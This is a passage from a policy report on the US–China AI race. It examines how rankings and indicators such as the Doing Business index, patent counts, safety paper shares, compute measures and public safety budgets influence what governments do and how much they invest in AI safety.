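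They also argue that a lead in AI tends to shrink because knowledge leaks. OpenAI kept quiet about how its first reasoning model, o1, worked, but its release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach could succeed. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Companies also train models on the outputs of better ones. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which it attributed to three Chinese companies. Customers also have little reason to stay with the first seller, since they can switch models easily and often care more about cost or speed than about having the most capable model.

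Arbel and Tokson concede that some technological leads have lasted for decades, such as those in stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads rest on factories and manufacturing know-how that are hard to copy, so their argument is stronger against benchmark scores as a measure of leadership than against chips as one. They also recognise that AI able to improve itself could compound a lead, but expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let rivals catch up. This is probably their weakest point. A few months of compounding could matter a great deal even if the lead eventually closed, and by September Amodei was writing that AI had advanced extremely fast since the summer.

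In Emery-Xu and colleagues' terms, Arbel and Tokson are saying that the prize is small and the race not very decisive. If so, governments have little to gain by cutting corners, but they act on what they believe the stakes to be. Asked that September whether he would support slowing AI down, President Trump answered "Whoever wins AI wins", according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026). Arbel and Tokson quote Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Arbel and Tokson worry that such talk creates the race it describes, since each country takes the other's spending as proof of hostile intent. A ranking with the United States and China at the top could have the same effect.

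Their opponents think that falling behind is itself a safety risk. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because leading countries can shape the rules and norms for AI, and it calls compute the most important ingredient. As an American developer, it would also benefit commercially from an American lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls for slower progress so that risk prevention can keep up, but also warns that not building AI at all could leave it to authoritarian powers. According to The News International, he said the United States can slow down only to the extent that China doesn't catch up.

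These positions are more consistent than they may sound. In the public-information version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows, and a close race is the most dangerous kind. Amodei made a similar point in a ChinaTalk interview, saying that his worry about races didn't conflict with his support for export controls and that evenly matched rivals concerned him most. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in Stafford's model, a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. China could also use the argument for a wider lead to justify going faster.

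Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe four races, over innovation, military use, economic use and the world's AI infrastructure, and a fifth "race to the bottom" on safety that both countries should avoid. They want the United States to compete in the first four while sharing information with China about AI accidents and safety methods. A single leadership metric could hardly capture all these aims and concerns.

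The size of the lead matters most for safety work, because a lead makes AI safer only if the leader gives up some of it to take precautions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader does so willingly because it also wants to avoid a disaster. But precautions narrow the published gap, so a government that judges itself by that gap has a reason to take fewer of them. A government that aimed for a sufficient lead, say six months, could slow down once it had more than that, whereas one that wants the largest possible lead will never have more than it wants.

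## Statistical studies of indicators that became targets: business rankings, patents and papers

Studies of older indicators that governments turned into targets show that governments respond to them. There is much less evidence about what happens to unmeasured work. Researchers have not yet tested whether AI rankings change what governments do.

### The Doing Business ranking

The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business index ranked nearly every country by how quickly and cheaply a company could complete tasks such as registering as a business or enforcing a contract. Bank staff deliberately used a ranking, writing in 2005 that "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win". Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, investigated whether governments changed their rules to climb the index.

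In English-language news stories from 2016 that quoted senior officials from 26 countries, officials from half of the countries committed to a target rank in the business index. By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used the index to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. Countries with committees also climbed about twice as far per reform, which suggests that they picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. However, the committees may not have caused the extra reforms, because a government that already wanted to deregulate would be more likely to set one up. There is also no record of when each committee started, so reforms before and after cannot be compared.

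A stricter test uses the date of the first full ranking, which the World Bank published in 2006, although it had put the underlying data online from 2002. Doshi and colleagues followed four measures of how hard it is to start a business (procedures, days, cost and minimum capital) in 134 countries, and adjusted for factors such as national income and World Bank loans. All four improved faster after 2006. But rules had already been getting lighter every year. After allowing for that trend, only cost and the number of procedures showed an extra fall, of about 5% and 2% respectively. If the ranking had no effect, chance alone would produce results that strong about 6% of the time.

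These effects are small, but a permanent effect of this size would eventually cut costs by about 15% and procedures by 9%, because each year's value in the statistical model depends partly on the previous year's. The test may also understate the ranking's influence, because the World Bank had already published lists of the best and worst performers in 2005.

Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment on 150 American investment professionals. All of them read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country, taken from data on India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. Participants then rated their willingness to recommend investing on a seven-point scale. The group that saw 130th scored 1.1 points lower than the group that saw 30th, and about 1 point lower than the group that saw no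 rank (0.6 after adjusting for the investors' backgrounds). A rank of 30th had no measurable advantage over no rank. This suggests that a low rank hurts a government more than a high rank helps it, although the experiment measured only stated willingness to recommend a hypothetical country, not actual investment.

A second experiment, on members of the Indian public, is closer to the rivalry between the United States and China. All participants read that India ranked 130th, but the rank given for China varied. Those who read that China ranked high considered India's rank more important.

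India also shows how a business ranking can shape policy in detail. Prime Minister Narendra Modi set a target of 50th place, and later 30th. About a month after he announced the effort, officials published 46 proposals that matched the index's components almost exactly. The government then ranked India's states in a similar way. India eventually climbed 30 places in one year.

Doshi and colleagues did not assess whether the reforms were good, or whether governments neglected other work to make them. They cite a study that compared the index with surveys of firms and found that the formal rules were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Environmental critics complained that the index favoured fast permits over environmental assessments. An AI ranking that rewarded speed would similarly penalise safety testing before release.

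### How the ranking ended

A government can also improve its rank by pressuring the compilers. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by lawyers the World Bank hired, describes how this worked in China's case. In October 2017, the finished *Doing Business 2018* report ranked China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their country's rank, and the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital.

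Senior managers asked staff to find ways to raise China's rank. Staff calculated that adding Hong Kong's data would lift China to 70th, but management rejected that for political reasons. A small group then looked for data points that were open to question and changed three of them, which raised China's score by nearly a point and returned it to 78th. In the 2020 edition, staff changed Saudi Arabia's data to move it above Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. Machen and colleagues stress that they are not accusing Chinese or other government officials of doing anything improper.

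The World Bank (2021) paused the report after staff raised concerns internally in June 2020, and discontinued it in September 2021.

### What carries over to AI rankings

AI rankings probably have less influence than Doing Business did. From 2010 to 2017, Doing Business received 65% of online media mentions among eight competing business indices, so a government couldn't easily ignore a bad result. No AI ranking is as dominant, and the main ones disagree so much that a government can often find a better result in another ranking. It is also easier to abolish a registration procedure than to attract private investment in AI.

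The experience with Doing Business suggests that governments will respond most to the parts of an AI ranking that they can change easily, such as whether the country has a strategy. If compilers added an indicator for safety, governments would probably meet it in the easiest way too. If the indicator were whether a country has a safety institute, governments might create institutes with hardly any staff, so the number of testers would be a better indicator.

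Saudi Arabia and Uzbekistan both had Doing Business reform committees in 2015, and both now have target ranks for AI. They already know how to organise ministries around an index, and if the investor experiment is a guide, countries low in a ranking have the most reason to do so. The United States and China are at or near the top of most AI rankings and don't need high ranks to attract investors. Status and fear of each other probably matter more to them.

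Governments could put similar pressure on compilers of AI rankings, and outsiders would find it hard to detect changes to the data in most of those rankings. Fattorini and colleagues reported in 2024 that Stanford's ranking used only public data, while the data behind the Oxford, IMF and Tortoise indices were not public.

### What an AI patent count includes

Patent offices worldwide granted about 131,000 AI patents in 2024, up from fewer than 4,000 in 2010, according to Stanford HAI, which uses a European Patent Office database. The count includes much more than AI models. One American patent covers a system that predicts where natural hazards will strike and maps the infrastructure they threaten. Denmark's AI patents mostly concern energy and wind turbines. A high count can therefore mean that a country's manufacturers use AI in their products, and it is a poor measure of the country's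 ability to build a frontier model.

The leader depends on what one counts:

| Measure | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents granted, 2024 | China, 74.2% | United States, 12.1% |
| AI patents granted per 100,000 people, 2024 | South Korea, 14.3 | Luxembourg, 12.3 |
| Citations received by AI patents, 2010–2024 | United States, 51.9% | China, 29.8% |

Patent filings are the easiest figure to raise, because an applicant only has to submit the paperwork and pay a fee. A grant means an examiner found the invention new, useful and not obvious, but standards differ between countries and the decision can take three or four years.

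Citations are meant to show which inventions influenced later ones. Stanford HAI estimates that 19% of American AI patents remain uncited after ten years, compared with 44% of Chinese ones. But the contrast between grants and citations in the table is partly due to timing. The citation figure goes back to 2010, and the United States had a much larger share of grants in the earlier years (42.8% in 2015). Older patents have also had longer to collect citations. Patents everywhere mostly cite others from the same country, though American filings cite Chinese patents far more often than Chinese filings cite American ones.

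Analysts can also count patent families, which are sets of filings for the same invention in different countries. Counting only families with filings in at least two countries removes many weak patents, because patenting abroad is expensive and firms tend to do it only for inventions they consider valuable. This would probably reduce China's lead, though it also favours exporters over firms that sell only at home.

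### What happened when China paid for patents

Shanghai began subsidising patents in 1999, and by 2007, 29 of 30 Chinese provinces had similar programmes. Dang and Motohashi (2015), in *Patent statistics*, tested whether the subsidies led to more invention or only to more patents. They matched patent records with a survey of large and medium-sized industrial firms to compare each firm's patents with its research spending. If firms in provinces with subsidies get more patents from the same research spending, the extra patents probably don't represent extra invention.

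In a pre-publication version, Dang and Motohashi estimated that subsidies raised a typical firm's applications by 23% and its granted patents by 26%. In the published abstract, the estimated increase in patent counts is more than 30%. An earlier study they cite found an effect on filing of up to 160%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Patent counts still correlated with research spending and financial results, so they were a meaningful but inflated measure.

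Grants rose as much as applications, which is surprising because examiners should have rejected the weakest filings. The way provinces paid explains this. Some covered the filing fee whether or not the application succeeded. An early version of the study, summarised in a Dang and Motohashi working paper, found that these subsidies encouraged low-quality filings and lowered the share that examiners approved. Other provinces paid a reward only for granted patents, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 in Tibet. Dang and Motohashi found that these rewards led firms to narrow their claims, which define what a patent protects. A narrow claim is easier to get approved but also easier for a competitor to avoid. They measured narrowness by counting the nouns in each claim, on the principle that every added detail narrows it.

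So paying for a better measure moved the problem elsewhere. The same could happen with safety testing. If a government paid an institute for each model tested, the institute could run short tests. If the government paid only for tests that found a problem, the institute could choose weak models to test.

Studies disagree about whether patent quality suffered. *Could Government Lead the Way?* compared Chinese provinces from 1995 to 2010 and found that subsidies raised both the number of patents and several measures of their quality, though the effects faded over time. The subsidies may have raised quality by helping capable firms pay for good patents. But the provinces that could afford subsidies may also have been the ones where firms were improving, which is harder to rule out with provincial averages than with Dang and Motohashi's data on individual firms. *Haste Makes Waste?* (Cao, Jiang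 and colleagues, 2022) reports that average quality fell steadily as China's share of the world's patent applications rose to 46% in 2020.

Another Chinese programme gave tax cuts to firms in favoured industries, based partly on how many patents they held. *Bureaucratic Bean Counting and Patent Subsidies* estimates that the programme reduced the revenue patents could generate by about 530 million yuan a year, or 42%. About half of the loss came from trade in patents, because firms could buy them to qualify for the tax cut even if another firm would have used the invention better. The estimate depends on a fitted economic model, but the same problem could plausibly arise wherever a government rewards owning something that can be bought.

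Some applicants filed patents only for the subsidy, which could exceed the cost of filing, according to Landslide (2022), an American Bar Association magazine. An industry of agencies helped them. The Chinese government later announced that it would phase out all patent subsidies, and its five-year plan now has a target for high-value patents. This should discourage junk filings, but officials still have a number to reach, and applicants may learn to meet the government's definition of "high-value", whatever it is.

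Junk patents probably divert little effort from safety work, since they take up patent agents' time more than researchers'. A target for valuable patents could divert more, because meeting it requires real research, and some of the people who do that research could otherwise have worked on safety.

### How much safety work can be patented

A filter that blocks dangerous requests, a system that monitors AI agents, or a new training method might qualify for a patent. The discovery that a model deceives its users wouldn't qualify, and neither would a test result, however important. Patents therefore reward security and reliability products more than evaluation, and much of alignment research can't be patented.

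It's also unclear whether governments should want safety patents. A patent's owner can stop other developers from using the technique or charge them for it, but the public benefits most if every developer adopts it. Publishing a technique in a paper doesn't give anyone that control.

Stanford HAI's patent figures have no category for AI safety. Searching for the word "safety" would pick up patents on car brakes, factory equipment and hazard maps, and miss AI safety patents that use other words. Until someone classifies the patents more carefully, a country's patent count can't show whether it is doing any AI safety work.

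### How much AI research is about safety

Papers are easier to classify. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* covers every paper accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. A language model read the title and abstract of each of the 55,794 papers and sorted it into one of four classes: safety, reliability, ethics, or general capabilities. Safety's share has grown quickly:

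| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The classifier can make mistakes, especially near the boundary between safety and reliability, and an abstract doesn't always show what a paper is for. The count also leaves out workshop papers, reports and blog posts, where researchers publish much of their safety work. It has no breakdown by country.

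The best figures by country come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO uses a much broader definition and a far larger collection of papers. The table below combines its AI safety figures for 2019 to 2024 with Stanford HAI's shares of all AI papers in 2024.

| | Share of all AI papers | Share of safety papers | Share of most-cited safety papers | Growth in safety papers, 2019–2024 |
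|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7.3% | 21% | 30% | 66% |
| China | 17.8% | 12% | 16% | 365% |
| India | 7.6% | 4% | 2% | 1,481% |

The United States' share of AI safety papers is almost three times its share of all AI papers, while China's share of safety papers is about a third smaller than its share of all AI papers. The exact ratios mean little, because the two sources cover different periods and Stanford HAI couldn't identify a country for 39% of the papers from 2024. But in ETO's own data, too, Chinese authors are less common in safety research than in AI research overall. This may be partly because ETO leaves out papers published only in Chinese. China's rapid growth suggests that the gap is closing.

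ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research worldwide from 2018 to 2023. A rough calculation for 2019 to 2024 gives a little under 3%. The country shares imply about 56,000 safety papers, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* implies nearly 2 million AI papers in English overall.

ETO trained a model to recognise safety papers and warns that it sometimes includes papers that don't belong. Changes in the data can also affect a country's share as much as changes in research. The American share of safety papers was 30% in the edition for 2018 to 2023 and 21% in the next. The new edition replaced only one of the six years, which could hardly cause such a fall, but ETO had also improved its records of where authors work. A government with a target for its share of safety papers could have missed it just because those records improved.

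The definition of safety matters just as much. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) sorted 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics by keyword. About 45% used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms, and the rest used both, so counting ethics as safety would roughly double the total. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classifies 69,290 conference papers, limits its safety class to misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risks from highly capable systems. That class roughly covers alignment research and frontier model evaluation, while ETO's category also includes much of the wider safety work.

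### Do paper counts reward safety research?

A simple count of papers gives a safety paper the same credit as any other, so it neither favours nor directly discourages safety research. Stanford's ranking favours it slightly, because a safety paper can count towards both the research pillar and the small responsible AI pillar. But any paper count rewards work that researchers can finish quickly and publish, which excludes most tests of unreleased models.

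The topics of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference study are consistent with this. Interpretability has 657 papers and alignment training has 457, but tests for dangerous capabilities have only 55 and biological risk has 3. Some work on biological risk is presumably too dangerous to publish, and some appears in reports instead.

The topics also give a rough idea of how much safety research could lead to patents. Adversarial robustness, safeguards and monitoring are the most likely to produce something a company could patent, and they make up about 24% of the papers. Including all of alignment training would raise the share to 43%. Even by that generous estimate, patent counts would miss more than half of safety research, all of which a paper count could include.

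Citation measures appear to favour AI safety research. In ETO's data for 2018 to 2023, the average safety paper had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI paper. A university that rewarded citations would give its researchers some reason to move into safety, at least into its popular topics. But a few famous papers can raise an average a lot, and the average is a poor guide to how often papers on a new or unfashionable topic are cited. American safety papers from 2019 to 2024 averaged 48 citations and Indian ones 13, so the reward would also depend on where the researcher works.

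The effect of a venue's prestige is less clear. From 2019 to 2024, safety made up 1.9% of papers at the three conferences, compared with roughly 3% in ETO's broader collection, though the conference study also defined safety more narrowly. By 2026 the conference share had risen to 8.3%, which suggests that reviewers at the most prestigious venues are now quite willing to accept safety papers.

These figures don't measure what happens when a government sets a target for papers, but they do show that safety research can grow quickly without one. Most of the recent growth came from outside the specialised safety organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a safety organisation or funder that the study tracked, compared with 150 of the 954 checkable papers in 2026. Many of the other authors probably work in ordinary university departments, where publications affect hiring and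 promotion, and counting papers evidently didn't stop them from choosing safety research.

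## Spending records: public computing power and public money for safety

Governments have committed from about six to more than two hundred times as much money to public computing power as to safety. These ratios are rough, and even accurate ones wouldn't show who uses the machines, since the same supercomputer can run the experiments safety researchers need or train a commercial model.

### Counting chips, speed and power

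To account for the difference between old and new chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. They divide each chip's top speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing power at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Top speeds come from manufacturers' specifications, and chips in real use may run much slower.

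Governments more often quote operations per second, and they don't all count the same kind of operation. China's "East Data, West Computing" project aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops in 2025, as Hanso (2025) reports in *More than Meets the AI*. Britain's target of 420 AI exaflops for its AI Research Resource looks like more. But China's figure is for 32-bit numbers and Britain's is for 8-bit ones. An H100 can do up to 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second (with a shortcut that skips zeros) but only 67 trillion 32-bit operations. Britain's target therefore converts as follows:

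420 exaflops ÷ 3,958 trillion operations per second ≈ 106,000 chips

106,000 chips × 67 trillion operations per second ≈ 7 exaflops at 32 bits

Measured in the same unit, China's target was about 42 times Britain's, but it covers the country's total computing capacity, while Britain's covers only its public research machines.

The TOP500, a twice-yearly list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranks machines by how fast they calculate with 64-bit numbers, which suit physics better than AI. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that a Chinese machine, LineShine, took first place in June with 2.198 exaflops, ahead of the American El Capitan with 1.809. On another test, which allows shorter numbers for part of the work, El Capitan leads by 16.7 exaflops to 7.9. El Capitan's score is 9.2 times its result on the first test, while LineShine's is only 3.6 times its own, because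 LineShine has no chips designed for shorter numbers.

Ranking by the number of machines instead of speed changes the order again. The table combines speeds from the June list with totals from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

| | Fastest machine (exaflops, 64-bit) | Machines on the list |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2.198 | 30 |
| United States | 1.809 | 162 |
| Germany | 1.000 | 41 |
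| Japan | 0.442 | 44 |

China ranks first in one column and last in the other. Owners choose whether to submit their machines, and the November edition of TOP500 (2026) mentions that nobody reported another large Chinese system, so China's true total may be higher.

Megawatts are easier to check from outside, because satellites can photograph a data centre's cooling equipment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, used such images to study a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Its *Huawei Horinger* lists 170 megawatts of computing equipment there, with computing power equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 480 per megawatt. A site planned near Atlanta for OpenAI and Microsoft would have the equivalent of about 970 per megawatt, on Epoch AI's rough figures. A government that counted megawatts would give both sites the same credit for the same electricity,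 though the American site would provide about twice the computing power.

### Compute in a country, compute its firms own and compute its government controls

According to Chatham House, a London think tank, Britain's AI action plan distinguishes between computing power that the public sector owns or allocates, private computing power in Britain, and computing power that partners provide from abroad. The distinction matters for safety because a government can reserve time for safety researchers only on machines it controls. It can inspect private data centres on its soil and regulate companies based there, but it usually needs a law to do so.

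Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* has the latest estimates by location, which rely on customs records. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers who owns AI chips, and Stanford HAI counts supercomputers that governments own or back.

| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power delivered since 2022, by location | 72% of the world total | About 10% |
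| AI computing power at the end of 2025, by owner | 71% for the five largest companies alone | Just over 5% |
| State-backed AI supercomputers, 2025 | 41 (all of North America) | 85 |

The United States is far ahead in the first two rows and well behind in the third. The third row counts machines regardless of size, and it includes public-private partnerships. Even so, a Chinese official and an American one could each quote a true figure that puts their own country first.

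Smuggling may explain much of the gap between 10% and 5% for China. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out smuggled chips, and its median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about 4% of the world total. The ownership share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share of AI compute at around 11% when measured in gigawatts, twice its share of computing speed in data from the same source.

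None of these figures shows who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many machines are available remotely, so a model developer in one country can rent a machine in another. Epoch AI's ownership figures leave out the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The United Arab Emirates will host a one-gigawatt data centre cluster for OpenAI's Stargate project, but it may not control the computing power it hosts.

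### What the public programmes have bought

Britain put £250 million into the first stage of its AI Research Resource, which consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Neither machine was fully operational in July 2024, according to a ministerial answer in Parliament. The government has since commissioned an evaluation from the consultants London Economics, who called the speed of the set-up "remarkable" (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*). Researchers at 43 universities have used the machines for 414 projects.

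The remaining expansion depends on the price of computing falling by nearly four fifths. The first stage cost about £12 million per AI exaflop (£250 million ÷ 21), and the government expects to pay about £2.5 million for each of the other 399. DSIT (2026), the British science department, announced £36 million in January to make the Cambridge facility six times as powerful. Up to £750 million more is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will serve other sciences as well as AI.

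Isambard-AI fell from eleventh to fifteenth in the ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th, as other countries built more machines of their own. A government that wanted to keep its place in the ranking would have to keep buying computers.

It is hard to tell how much compute Britain needs. Technopolis, another consultancy, estimated for the government that current demand for AI compute is 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, and that national facilities meet about 15% of British demand for advanced compute. These figures can't refer to the same total. Isambard-AI has 5,448 chips, which can provide at most 48 million hours a year, just over 0.1% of 33 billion. The 15% probably reflects the consultants' survey, which over-represented people who already used national facilities. The estimate of total demand is also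 implausible for one country, since 33 billion hours would keep almost four million H100s running constantly, more than a fifth of the world's stock.

The EU's best-known public supercomputer is JUPITER in Germany, which reached exactly one exaflop on the TOP500's main test and is still the only European machine at that level. By late 2025 the EU had chosen 19 "AI factories", centres that give start-ups and researchers time on public supercomputers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for planned "gigafactories", which would be much larger than the AI factories.

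India has budgeted 45.63 billion rupees (about $550 million) to subsidize access to privately owned chips, and by the end of 2025 the scheme offered more than 38,000 chips. South Korea's government set aside 1.46 trillion won (roughly $1 billion) in 2025 for 13,000 advanced chips that cloud companies would install and run. That is a small part of the $75 billion investment in sovereign AI that Chatham House says the country announced in June 2025.

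Canada's 2024 budget committed C$2 billion over five years to public supercomputers, help for companies that build data centres, and subsidies for companies that rent computing time. The November 2025 budget promised C$925.6 million for public AI infrastructure, but C$800 million of it came from money the government had already set aside. Adding up announcements would therefore overstate the total.

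### The same governments' money for safety

Britain's AI Security Institute has given its budget as £66 million a year. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says the institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. Canada gave its safety institute C$50 million over five years. India's AI programme has a "safe and trusted AI" budget of 20.5 crore (205 million) rupees, which also covers the country's safety institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US institute in fiscal 2024.

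| Country | Public compute | Safety | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £2 billion over five years, or £400 million a year | £66 million a year | 400 ÷ 66 ≈ 6 |
| Canada | C$2 billion over five years | C$50 million over five years | 2,000 ÷ 50 = 40 |
| United States | About $600 million for El Capitan | $10 million for one year | 600 ÷ 10 = 60 |
| India | 4,563 crore rupees over five years | 20.5 crore rupees over five years | 4,563 ÷ 20.5 ≈ 223 |

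The American ratio is the least fair of the four because it compares the price of a machine that will run for years with one year of salaries and running costs. If El Capitan lasts five years, it costs $120 million a year before electricity, and the ratio falls to 12. El Capitan is also only partly an AI machine, since its main job is nuclear weapons research, and the figure leaves out the government's other supercomputers.

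India's and Canada's ratios are more reliable because they compare sums over the same period. But India's safety money also pays for work on bias and deepfakes, so even less of it goes to alignment research or model testing. Some of Canada's compute money helps companies build their own data centres. All four ratios also compare computing power, which is expensive, with safety research, which is much cheaper. A ratio of 1 would be a strange goal, because a country could hire every alignment researcher it could find and still spend much less than it would on one large supercomputer.

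These records leave out private spending on both computing power and safety. Google alone owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, about 47 times what the British government hopes to have in its public research machines by 2030. Companies also fund safety research on their own models, and no government's accounts include that spending.

For the other institutes, staff numbers are more informative than budgets. South Korea planned about 30 people for its institute, which is part of a large state-funded electronics laboratory. That is about as many as Japan's institute has, and half as many as the American institute or the EU's AI Office. The 13,000 chips from South Korea's 2025 purchase come to more than 400 per planned employee, compared with 27 Isambard-AI chips per employee at the British institute. The European Commission has also offered a contract worth about €9 million for outside help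 with testing models under the AI Act. The €20 billion gigafactory fund is more than 2,000 times as large, but a single contract is a poor stand-in for a safety budget.

Grants for alignment research are smaller still. The British institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, and by February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million. Expanding the AI Research Resource gets over £1 billion, about 37 times as much. Part of the Alignment Project's money comes from companies, charities and the Canadian institute, and researchers abroad can apply. A separate £5 million Challenge Fund offers grants of up to £200,000 for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Most of that is wider safety work rather than alignment research.

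British spending doesn't look like a simple case of crowding out, though. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, twice the extra £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies. The announcement doesn't give a period for the institute's money. If the government spread it over three years on top of the existing budget, the institute would have £106 million a year and Britain's ratio would fall from 6 to just under 4.

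*Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts the whole package at more than £700 million. About £415 million of it is labelled as security spending: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the institute, £70 million for a centre that finds software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. Most of the £415 million pays for using AI against biological threats and hackers, and only the institute's share is clearly for finding out what AI models themselves might do. A government that reported the full £415 million as safety spending would overstate its spending on safety more than threefold.

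### Who gets time on the machines

The British government did consider safety when it paid for its public computers. Contracts Finder (2025), the official register of public contracts, lists "safer AI" among the policy objectives that the consultants had to evaluate, alongside scientific output, skills and AI adoption. In 2023, the government also promised its safety testers priority access to the new supercomputers, but that promise does not show how many hours they have used.

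In late 2025 the UK government listed three routes for everyone else, none specifically for safety. One offered small companies up to 20,000 chip-hours to develop products before launch. The government also announced a separate call offering between 200,000 and 1,000,000 chip-hours for using AI in science, the upper figure being enough to occupy all of Isambard-AI for about a week. Companies in which the government's Sovereign AI fund has invested get dedicated access, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. Alignment researchers can apply through the general routes, and some of the 414 university projects may well be theirs, but Salmon gives no figure for safety projects.

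Reserving even a small share would make a noticeable difference to a field this size. Five per cent of Isambard-AI's time is about 2.4 million chip-hours a year. If a chip-hour costs £2 to rent commercially, that time is worth nearly £5 million, about as much as the whole Challenge Fund. But if the machine were full, the government would have to turn other users away.

That could happen soon. The consultants found that capacity met demand in the period they studied, but that the machines were beginning to fill up, especially as the Sovereign AI fund gave more companies access. While a machine has spare capacity, safety projects don't displace other work, and more compute means more research of every kind. Once it is full, any hour a start-up uses is unavailable to safety researchers. Public compute could therefore stop being a complement to safety work within a year, even if the published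 capacity stays the same.

The United States has a better example of computing time that favours safety. Its National AI Research Resource shares public and donated computing time with researchers, and the pilot opened in January 2024 with a call for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. That phrase covers more than alignment, but it gave safety researchers a reason to apply, which reporting total exaflops does not.

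Testing bodies need compute as well. The AI Security Institute warned in July 2026 that cheap tests can underestimate a model's hacking abilities, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model that fails to break into a system in ten attempts might succeed in a thousand, and a tester who can afford only ten will report that it is safe. This is good evidence that compute and evaluation complement each other.

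But a public supercomputer often doesn't provide the compute testers lack. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI don't give testers copies of their most advanced models, so testers mostly have to run them on the companies' own systems. For closed models, credits from the developer may be more useful than a supercomputer in Bristol. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab is to get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Public machines are most useful for experiments on models that anyone can download, and a good deal of alignment research is of this kind.

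### When the total is what counts

The opposing view is that counting chips rewards governments for building machines, whatever the machines are used for. The records give this view some support. A companion report to the British evaluation estimates a return of six pounds for every pound of public spending on AI compute, and about two fifths of users told the evaluators that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Officials can cite these figures when they seek money for the next machine, but they have no similar figure for safety.

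Government spending on the chip industry can also far exceed safety budgets. In June 2026 the UK government announced £1.1 billion for the British chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). That is more than nine times what it added to the AI Security Institute's budget four months later.

But this doesn't prove that compute targets took money from safety. Britain has both the most precise compute target of these countries and the best-funded institute, and both budgets have grown. Its government may simply want to spend on AI in general. India has a compute target and hardly any safety budget, so a country can evidently set such a target without funding much safety work. Settling the matter would take a record of a safety proposal that lost its funding to a compute project, or of one that went ahead only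 because the computer existed.

### What a regulator can learn from a chip count

Chip counts have another possible use for safety, which is to show where somebody could train a large model. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose each H100-class chip achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about 40% of its top speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Isambard-AI would then need

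10²⁵ ÷ (5,448 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 4.6 million seconds, or about 53 days

The world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has the computing power of roughly 1.2 million H100 chips by Epoch AI's estimates, and could do it in about six hours. A government with a list of data centres and their sizes could therefore work out which ones to ask about and how soon each might produce a dangerous model. Ownership figures would shorten the list of people to call, since Epoch AI estimates that five American companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute.

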